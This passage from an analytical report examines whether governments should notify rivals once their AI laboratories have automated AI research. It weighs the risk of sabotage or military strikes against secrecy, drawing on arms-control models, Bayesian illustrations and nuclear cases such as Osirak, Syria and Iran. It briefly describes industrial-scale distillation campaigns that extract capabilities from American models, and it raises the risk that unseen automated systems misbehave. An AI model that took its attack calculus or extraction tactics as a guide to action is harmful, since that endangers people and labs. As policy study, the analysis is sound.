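Delaney's 25 percent is the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by at least six months. This differs from the chance that China attacks, because it excludes cases in which China attacks and the United States fights on, as well as attacks that achieve only a short delay. It also covers threats. Delaney observes that a US government that expected sabotage might choose not to race, at least visibly, which could slow AI development without any attack. The first two premises alone give 42 percent, which is closer to the chance of an attack but still counts only attacks that work.

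Neither figure measures how much a notice would change the chance of attack. One argument that Delaney lists would make the change small, namely that American security is probably too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside US projects. Another is that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, which would make the change larger because an American notice might change their minds.

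### How far the idea has reached policy

Proposals to attack data centres are older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that countries should agree to a moratorium on frontier AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted force to uphold an international agreement, whereas under MAIM each state would decide for itself whether to act. By December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) included military preemption among the positions in the American debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. That debate also included calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project".

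RAND has also been rehearsing how the US government might handle an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an acute threat to national or economic security that is also a step towards transformative AI.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, written by former White House official Jacob Stokes and published on 27 August 2026, recommends that policymakers rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project to work out what would justify it and what form it could take. Stokes's eight other recommendations include putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China, tracking key performance thresholds for frontier AI, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes doesn't assume that AGI would bring dominance, because a state would still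 have to turn it into wealth and military power, and warns that its arrival might not be sudden or observable. The recommendation doesn't require the exercise to cover automated AI research, though its designers could include it as an earlier point for intervention.

Press coverage focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare drills for measures up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres. The CNAS report, in a passage Wilkins quotes, discusses how a state that had fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French trade-press article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes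 called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

Stokes also spoke about strikes at an online event, and said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. A notice from Beijing that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research would be an obvious candidate for such intelligence. In September, the military channel of the Chinese portal China.com covered the proposal under a headline that called it extremely reckless. The headline doesn't establish the Chinese government's view, but officials in Beijing almost certainly saw the story. If they have to decide whether to notify Washington, they will know that a prominent American think tank has recommended rehearsing an intervention.

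Recommendations like these don't commit a government. Mazarr judges that so far neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The two governments' incident channel is more consistent with a gradual contest than with a standoff of mutual threats. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Both this suggestion and Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about preventive war are inferences from Russia's weak position.

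Public positions don't fully reveal what armed forces are preparing. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that military cyber units prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. A government could therefore be able to sabotage a laboratory long before its leaders had any policy on when to do so. The state deciding whether to send a notice would badly want to know about such preparations, and would probably have to spy to find out.

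## Why a state might stay silent, and what silence risks

A government that fears sabotage has an obvious reason to say nothing about automated research. The fourth premise is that the government can also keep the secret, and that silence will leave it better off.

### Openness that shows a rival where to strike

States sign far fewer arms agreements than they would benefit from. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that inspectors will learn how to attack the state they inspect. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to destroy it. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

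In their model, a state that could arm in secret keeps to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the value the deal creates;
- G is what success would gain the state, compared with its position if the rival caught and punished it;
- k is the cost of the effort;
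- δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one.

Faster research calls for closer monitoring. Suppose S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival has to be able to detect it about 10 percent of the time. Raising the chance of success to 30 percent raises the required detection rate to 56 percent.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They also set a security requirement that the monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. If the rival needed a 56 percent chance of detection, but monitoring that gave it more than a 40 percent chance would also reveal how to disable the laboratory, no agreement would satisfy both sides.

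In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful to an attacker, even if one side could quickly gain a decisive capability and the other could respond only slowly. So the speed of an intelligence explosion wouldn't by itself rule out an agreement. But this result assumes the two sides can make monitoring as good as they need, and no existing test could convince two rival governments that a laboratory is or isn't fully autonomous.

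The conflict is worse when a site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press, where civilian firms with no security role own the sites. American AI companies no longer fit that description well, and a Chinese inspector at OpenAI would be visiting a military supplier. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified military networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

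A notice is much less intrusive than an inspection, but Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness from which a rival may infer things the state didn't mean to disclose. For example, if a notice gave the number of chips used for automated research, an analyst could estimate how many were left for customers and the armed forces.

A state may also stay silent to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s British officials opposed arms inspections partly because their stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it if inspectors revealed the shortage. A government today might similarly want to hide how poorly its best AI laboratory is guarded.

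Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In talks over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. The treaty succeeded after the Americans settled for access to one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Nobody has yet built the equivalent for automated research.

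Concealment can also protect a laboratory directly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists hiding and hardening AI facilities as ways to convince a rival that an attack would fail. He also lists reassuring the rival through transparency, but a state that hides its facilities would largely have to give that up.

### When states reveal what they could hide

Some capabilities work only while they are secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new missile, which still works after the enemy learns of it, with techniques that exploit flaws the enemy could fix. Such techniques are hard to use for deterrence because an enemy may not believe a bare claim, and a demonstration could show it what to fix.

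States still reveal such capabilities at times. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to do so if they could replace the capability and the rival would struggle to counter it. Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In a podcast from International Security (2021), Long explained that the United States guarded this ability closely in the 1960s, because it gave unique warning of a major war and the Soviet Union could have countered it fairly easily. By the 1980s, the Americans were confident that Soviet shipyards would have great trouble building quiet submarines. Admirals then discussed the ability much more openly, including before Congress, to persuade Moscow that it couldn't compete.

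Unlike these secrets, automated research keeps working after a rival learns of it, but the same two considerations apply. A government with one vulnerable laboratory has no replacement, and a rival can respond by sabotaging the laboratory or stealing its models, so the government has good reason to hide it. Once several well-protected sites are running, the government has less to lose and might announce its success to discourage rivals from competing.

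Long also thinks disclosure is most useful in a long peacetime competition, when a state has time to turn the impression it makes into lasting political gains. A recursion that lasted only a few months would leave little time for that. The submarine case is also a limited guide, because American officials feared that the Soviet Union would build better submarines, while a rival that hears about automated research might attack the laboratory.

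A notice could also help a rival catch up, since engineers who know that a method works can spend money on it with more confidence. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the spread of technology in an exchange about Green and Long's argument. The risk is probably modest for automated research, because Chinese and American laboratories already pursue it openly. A rival would also learn more from the methods than from the news that they work, and a notice needn't describe the methods.

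### What a rival can infer from silence

Suppose a rival puts the chance that a state has crossed the threshold at 0.3. It expects a state that had crossed to say so with probability q, and one that had not crossed to send no notice. If it hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

p = 0.3(1 − q) / [0.3(1 − q) + 0.7]

The table also shows the rival's expected benefit from attacking, which is 20p with the invented values from the earlier attack condition.

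| Chance that a state that had crossed would say so (q) | Rival's belief after silence | Expected benefit of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 10 percent | 0.28 | 5.6 |
| 60 percent | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| 95 percent | 0.02 | 0.4 |

If attacking would do the rival 5 units of harm, the rival attacks in the first two cases and holds back in the other two. A rule that the rival trusts therefore protects states that have not crossed the threshold. But only states that have crossed it must choose whether to comply, and the rule exposes them to attack, because an honest notice would raise the benefit of attacking to about 19 units.

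The rule also helps a dishonest state hide. At a q of 60 percent, a state that has crossed the threshold and says nothing looks almost as harmless as one that hasn't crossed it. The rival's officials can work this out, and they will trust silence less if they expect cheating. With these numbers, silence stops offering protection once q falls below about 22 percent, which puts states with nothing to report in danger again. A government might sincerely want such a rule before its laboratories cross the threshold and want to break it afterwards.

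Kreps describes a similar problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that commits to transparency may fall behind one that defects. She suggests that China might conclude that secrecy would give it an advantage. But she also thinks even rivals have reason to avoid catastrophic mistakes and could build transparency in small, verifiable steps.

No government has publicly promised to report automated research, so q is probably low for both the United States and China. Their silence today therefore reveals very little and does little to reassure or alarm anyone.

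A sudden silence, by contrast, would suggest that a state had crossed the threshold. American companies publish a good deal about how far AI has taken over their research. Suppose the government would stop these reports in 80 percent of cases if its laboratories had crossed the threshold, and in 10 percent of cases if they hadn't. A rival that had put the probability of a crossing at 0.3 would raise it to 0.77 when the reports stopped. That is lower than the 0.95 it would reach after a believable notice, but still enough to justify an attack in the earlier illustration. A government that wanted to keep the crossing secret would have to let its companies keep publishing while making sure they revealed nothing important, which might require them to mislead their investors and customers.

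### False alarms and missed crossings

Without notices, a rival has to rely on its own intelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways this could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until China had an unbeatable lead.

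Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms or more efficient learning can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Automated research would be even harder to see from outside, because a laboratory could hand its experiments over to AI systems without adding buildings or chips.

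Suppose analysts detect 80 percent of laboratories that have crossed the threshold and raise a false alarm for 20 percent of those that have not. If 30 of 100 suspected laboratories have crossed it, the analysts will raise 24 correct alarms and 14 false ones, and miss 6 crossings. Each alarm would then have a 63 percent chance of being correct. If leaders attacked after every alarm, more than a third of their targets would be laboratories that had not crossed the threshold.

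Honest notices would reduce the number of threshold crossings that other states miss, but a government that fears attack has little reason to send them. Verified reports that a laboratory has *not* crossed the threshold would prevent many false alarms. A government that refuses to discuss its research at all loses this protection during the years before it has anything to hide.

Silence could also encourage spying. Arnold points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get there first. He also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress, which would make truthful reassurances harder to believe.

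Kreps worries about a long period of uncertainty, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. As a remedy, she recommends moderate openness, in which governments and companies could see published test results and the scale of computing while model designs stayed private.

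Her argument is convincing about attacks that result from mistakes, but less so about a rival that has correctly concluded it is falling behind, since better information would confirm its fears. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. If automated research arrives much sooner, governments will spend less time in doubt but also have less time to correct a mistake. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expects much faster progress and considers the speed itself dangerous, because companies that race will cut corners on safety and security.

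### When the secret comes out

A rival that discovers a hidden programme learns about both the technology and the attempt to conceal it. Under the earlier attack calculation, this could make the rival more willing to attack than an honest notice would. Iraq's experience suggests that such suspicion can persist after the hidden programme has ended.

Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards it kept hiding parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons work, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but American analysts had learned that it was good at concealment, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. According to Coe and Vaynman, their conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption.

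Iraq obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of its Special Security Office. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam did this to stay alive. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

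A government might similarly keep foreigners away from a laboratory to protect its models or to hide weak security, and a rival might conclude that the laboratory had automated its research. The comparison isn't exact, because Iraq was under international orders to disarm, whereas no state has a duty to disclose automated research. A notification agreement would create such a duty, and breaking it would look much worse than keeping quiet does now.

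A state may also be slow to learn that its secret has leaked. The American naval officer John Walker and his associates told the Soviet Union about the submarine tracking, and it redesigned its missile forces in response. Long says the United States took a while to realize what had happened. A government that concealed automated research could likewise keep planning as if its rival knew nothing, while the rival prepared an attack or copied the work.

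Secrecy also causes problems at home. Green and Long point out that so few American officials can see all of their country's secret programmes that policy suffers. In classified war games, some capabilities appear only as what one participant called "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon nobody has practised using may perform badly. With automated research, the greater worry is that fewer independent people would be able to notice the systems misbehaving, so a government that stayed silent to avoid an attack would accept a higher risk of an accident.

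### What happened after companies published

Governments have not yet sent each other notices of automated research, but companies have published something similar. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic released a report on how much of its research AI was doing. The report soon went viral, according to Fortune (2026), so foreign governments could easily have read it. If news of approaching automation provokes attacks, this report might have provoked one.

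Nobody has publicly linked an attack on an AI laboratory to the report. Fudan University's analysis, published on 17 June, treats the report largely as marketing. It notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, and that evidence of danger also served as evidence of technical leadership. The analysis is calm and does not suggest that China should try to stop the company.

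Chinese institutions responded more sharply to American attempts to hold China back. A few days before the report, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked an Anthropic policy paper that preferred a future in which the United States led China by 12 to 24 months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the state-run Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China also threatened "countermeasures" that month, but over possible American restrictions on Chinese models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

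American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by sending them millions of requests and training on the answers, a technique known as distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, dates the activity to at least late 2024, long before Anthropic's report. The purpose of the activity is to copy the models, and a company that depends on copying American models would lose by destroying the laboratory that makes them.

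The lack of a hostile response is weak evidence against the claim, mainly because a rival that would attack a fully automated laboratory had no reason to attack over what Anthropic and OpenAI said. Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet", and OpenAI, in a policy document published the same week, reported only preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement.

A rival also had reasons to discount Anthropic's report. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered doubts about it, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus's objection that faster programming under human supervision is very different from autonomous self-improvement. Anthropic also did not present its progress as a bid for national power. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) observes that the report's discussion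 of managing the transition never mentions China. A rival would find it harder to dismiss a confidential message from one president to another as advertising.

The episode proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a report of partial automation has a 2 percent chance of provoking a visible attack within six months if the claim is true, and a 1 percent chance if it is false. Someone who began with even odds on the claim should lower their confidence from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent after six months without a visible attack. Covert sabotage would weaken the evidence further, because a laboratory might mistake it for an ordinary fault or prefer not to talk about it.

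The episode is better evidence about notices of heavy assistance. Anthropic said publicly that AI was writing most of its code and doing a growing share of its research, and the only known foreign reaction was commentary. Governments could probably exchange that kind of information without much danger.

### How long a secret could last

Anthropic's remark that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos is fair when applied to satellites. But spies can also recruit employees and break into networks, and a company with thousands of staff and millions of customers gives them plenty of opportunities.

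Security at the leading laboratories can't reliably stop state hackers. Reviews described by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale devised by RAND (summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal, 2026). A laboratory at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. The companies are trying to improve, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have been hiring from American intelligence agencies.

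A government may need to keep the secret only until an attack would no longer work. A rival with a 10 percent chance of finding out each month has a 34 percent chance of doing so within four months and a 72 percent chance within a year. Silence is therefore a poor choice for a state that would need years to move its computers somewhere safer, and a much better one for a state that can secure its laboratory quickly.

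Commercial pressure makes secrecy harder. A company that automated its research would want to sell the better models it produced, and rivals could infer a good deal from a sudden run of releases. The government could order the company to withhold the models, but people would notice that too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, and the press was covering the dispute within days. Investors would also want to know why a company had stopped selling its best products.

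Secrecy would be easier for a small project under direct government control, on an isolated network and with no customers. It would probably also be easier for China. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, and Chinese companies have to assist their government whenever it asks. Many of them publish their models for anyone to download, but they could stop. The US government would find it harder to keep such a secret, and because American companies are ahead, it will probably be the first government that has to decide whether to try.

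## What happened when nuclear programmes were revealed, hidden or misjudged

No government has told a rival that it has automated AI research, so there is no direct record of how rivals respond to such news. Nuclear programmes are the nearest comparison. Since the 1940s, governments have announced or hidden their progress towards a weapon that could change the balance of power. Their rivals have sometimes misjudged that progress, and have sometimes responded by bombing nuclear facilities.

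### How often states attack, and whom

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had already begun. Allied saboteurs and bombers hit a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly raided Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in the 1991 Gulf War. The attacks that reached their targets damaged the programmes of only four countries: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. By comparison, a 2022 MIT News article on the work of the political scientist Vipin Narang reported that at least 29 countries had made some effort to go nuclear, and that 19 of them had tried to build a bomb.

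States have considered or planned attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have carried them out. Three times in the 1980s, Indian leaders considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. In 1967, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states.

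In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis behind the result on past fighting with the original data and code. They again got a coefficient of 2.845, almost three times its standard error, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The rerun did not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each historical case correctly.

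The three factors describe the relationship between the two states and the kind of government that might get the bomb, not how the attacker learned of the programme. If the same holds for AI, a state's identity may matter more than whether it sends a notice. Two of the factors apply to both the United States and China, whose troops fought each other in Korea and whose interests plainly diverge. The third, autocracy, applies only to China, which suggests that a Chinese notice to Washington would be more dangerous than an American one to Beijing. But Chinese officials may not find it reassuring that the United States is a democracy.

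The finding on retaliation needs more caution because the dataset includes serious consideration of an attack as well as actual strikes. It therefore groups governments that drew up plans but dropped them out of fear with governments that attacked. Fuhrmann's survey contains such governments. Officials in Delhi worried that "the international community would condemn us" if they bombed Kahuta, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. Fear of the consequences may keep many governments from carrying out an attack even if it does little to keep them from planning one.

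In *All Options on the Table*, Rachel Whitlark (2021) separates these two steps and argues that both depend largely on the individual leader. She uses archives to compare American presidents and Israeli prime ministers who faced nuclear programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. She argues that leaders consider preventive force only if they already believe that the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilising. Others think they can deter a new nuclear state and never ask for a plan to attack it.

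In *Article Review 91 on “Nuclear Beliefs”*, Volpe (2018) reviews Whitlark's earlier article on the subject and explains that Whitlark counts a leader as considering force only after the leader has brought in part of the national security bureaucracy and requested feasibility studies. By that standard, five presidents did not consider force against a clear threat: Truman (the Soviet Union), Johnson (China), Carter (Pakistan), the elder Bush (North Korea) and the younger Bush (Syria). At least two of these classifications are debatable. Johnson approved an approach to Moscow about possible joint action against China, and the younger Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed Syria's reactor with "no sweat". Volpe admires the article but also sees a few anomalies in its account of Johnson.

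Even so, the argument is a useful warning to anyone drafting a notification agreement. The sender can study the beliefs of the leader who would receive a notice now, but the agreement might still be in force under a successor whose beliefs are very different.

### Six cases

The table compares six cases on the same questions. The last column states which way each one cuts.

| Case | How the rival knew | How far the programme had gone | What the rival did | Bearing on the claim |
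|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Iraq had declared the reactor and admitted inspectors | Research reactor, not yet running | Israel bombed it | For silence: openness gave no protection |
| Syria, 2007 | Foreign intelligence found a hidden reactor | Weeks from completion | Israel bombed it | Against silence |
| Iraq, 2003 | Analysts presumed a hidden programme | No active programme | The United States invaded | Against silence |
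| China, 1963–64 | American satellites, spy planes and agents | Months from a test by 1964 | The United States considered an attack and declined | Against the idea that knowledge brings attack |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | Inspectors, then its own announcements | From making plutonium to a test | The United States considered an attack, then bargained | Against the claim, if the sender can retaliate |
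| Iran, 2002–26 | Exiles, spies and inspectors | Uranium enriched close to weapons grade | Sabotage, then air strikes and war | Mixed |

### Declared and bombed, hidden and bombed

France supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for peaceful research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, was inspecting it. Iranian jets slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran-Iraq War. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, in a raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the timing by saying that "later may be too late" (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*).

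Inspectors could check what Iraq was doing with the Osirak reactor, but they could not check Saddam Hussein's future intentions, which worried Israel. Israel's fear was also partly mistaken. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq meant to use Osirak to build up know-how rather than to make plutonium for bombs. Like those inspections, a notice that a laboratory had automated its research could describe the systems accurately and still leave the recipient just as worried about what the sender would do with them.

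Still, Israel had known about the reactor for years and had approached Iran about a joint strike as early as 1977, so no single disclosure set off the raid.

Iraq's response to the raid supports the fourth premise, that a state can stay silent and gain by it, more than any other case does. According to the Belfer Center brief, the attack on Iraq's declared reactor prompted a much more determined effort to get nuclear weapons, and by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of having them. An Iraqi nuclear scientist, Imad Khadduri, later said that before the raid "we were only dabbling". The second programme was secret, and no foreign air force attacked it until Iraq's invasion of Kuwait brought on a war for other reasons. Even then, American bombers missed some sites, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

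Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Narang says President Bashar al-Assad "came within weeks of the finish line" before Israeli jets bombed the reactor in September 2007. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

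Few leaders criticised Israel's 2007 attack in Syria, whereas many had condemned its raid on Osirak. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. Syria's lack of friends at the time may help explain the muted response, but its concealment probably also reduced the backlash against Israel. A government that has hidden a project can hardly protest at its destruction without admitting what it was. A state that lost a secret AI laboratory might be in the same position, and a rival could attack expecting little protest.

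Neither raid shows what would have happened if the target had behaved differently. Israel might have bombed a declared Syrian reactor too. Whatever the two countries disclosed about their programmes, they fit the pattern that Fuhrmann and Kreps found, because both had fought wars with Israel and had autocratic governments.

### Attacked over a programme that had ended

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows a rival acting on a mistaken belief, since Iraq had no nuclear programme left to destroy. American analysts had learned from Iraq's earlier concealment not to trust a lack of evidence. Malin lists the invasion among the preventive uses of force that failed because of poor intelligence.

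Inspectors had returned to Iraq before the war. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began within two weeks. This case weighs against the idea that verified reports of *no* crossing can prevent an attack. In the earlier illustration, inspectors reduced the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.05, but only because the rival trusted them. American leaders did not trust the inspectors' findings after a decade of Iraqi deception.

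The case is evidence against staying silent, because Iraq's earlier secrecy made its later reassurance worthless. It is an imperfect test, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam, and some of its officials would have favoured war whatever the inspectors found. A state that wants its reassurances about AI research to be believable probably has to start giving them well before it has anything to hide.

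### Two programmes that went ahead

The best-documented decision not to attack a nuclear programme concerns China's. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructed the decision from declassified American records. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955 and kept it secret. In December 1960 American intelligence called its evidence "fragmentary".

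John F. Kennedy nonetheless expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. He mused about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy China's facilities. His officials tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action, but Moscow refused. They also drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed commando raids with the government on Taiwan. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stayed on under Lyndon Johnson and still liked the idea of an attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

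Robert Johnson, a State Department official, then did the analysis that nobody had done for Kennedy. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia and that an attack would be dangerous and likely to fail. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at the Lop Nur test site. On 15 September the president's senior advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. Two weeks later the State Department told reporters that China might test a bomb at any time, to reduce the political effect by announcing the news first. China exploded the bomb on 16 October.

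American interest in attacking China's nuclear programme fell as evidence of the programme's progress improved. The White House was keenest on force in 1963, when it knew little, and had largely given up the idea by the time it was nearly sure that China would test a bomb. The change of president explains some of this. Johnson also faced an election within weeks and did not want a war with China while he was trying to limit the one in Vietnam. The case shows that a country can know about a rival's progress and decide not to attack, but it doesn't show that better information makes an attack less likely.

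American intelligence was also wrong about the bomb. Analysts assumed it would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and in August they predicted no test before the end of the year. The bomb actually used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. A commando raid on Baotou that summer would probably have left the material for the first bomb untouched. A rival attacking an AI project could easily make a similar mistake by destroying a large data centre while the automated research ran somewhere else.

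North Korea came closer to giving notice. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for some years.

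After that deal collapsed, North Korea became much more open about its nuclear programme. In February 2005 it declared that it had nuclear weapons. On 3 October 2006 it announced that it would test one, and six days later it did. Nobody bombed the test site, even though North Korea had warned its enemies that it was about to cross a dangerous threshold.

The announcement was safe largely because North Korea could retaliate against Seoul with artillery. Narang also argues that it could not have got nuclear weapons without shelter from China. By 2006 it had finished most of the dangerous work. It had been much less forthcoming in 1992, when its programme was easier to stop. Governments tend to announce when an attack would be too dangerous for the attacker or too late to stop the programme. Past announcements will therefore look safer than a prompt notice of automated research would be.

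### Iran

Iran has at various times hidden its nuclear work, disclosed part of it, accepted inspections and obstructed them, and its rivals have responded with sabotage, negotiation and war. Its hidden enrichment programme became public in 2002. In 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom, days before Western leaders revealed that they knew about it. No air strike followed either disclosure for many years. Meanwhile, the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet cyberweapon, and Israel assassinated several of Iran's nuclear scientists. A 2015 agreement limited the programme until the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

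On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. An air campaign on that scale takes months to prepare, so the finding cannot have started the planning, but it may have influenced the date or made the attack easier to justify. It may also have had no effect. Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, could have led to both the finding and the attack. American talks with Iran, which had begun in April, had also failed to produce a deal. The order of events is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

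The strikes reduced what outsiders knew about Iran's nuclear programme. Before them, inspectors could report how much enriched uranium Iran held. Afterwards, Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. A year later, the IAEA said in a confidential report that it had no information on the stockpile, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

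A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They cited Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, but President Trump had also spoken of regime change, so this war is weaker evidence about preventive attack than the first. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, then signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July.

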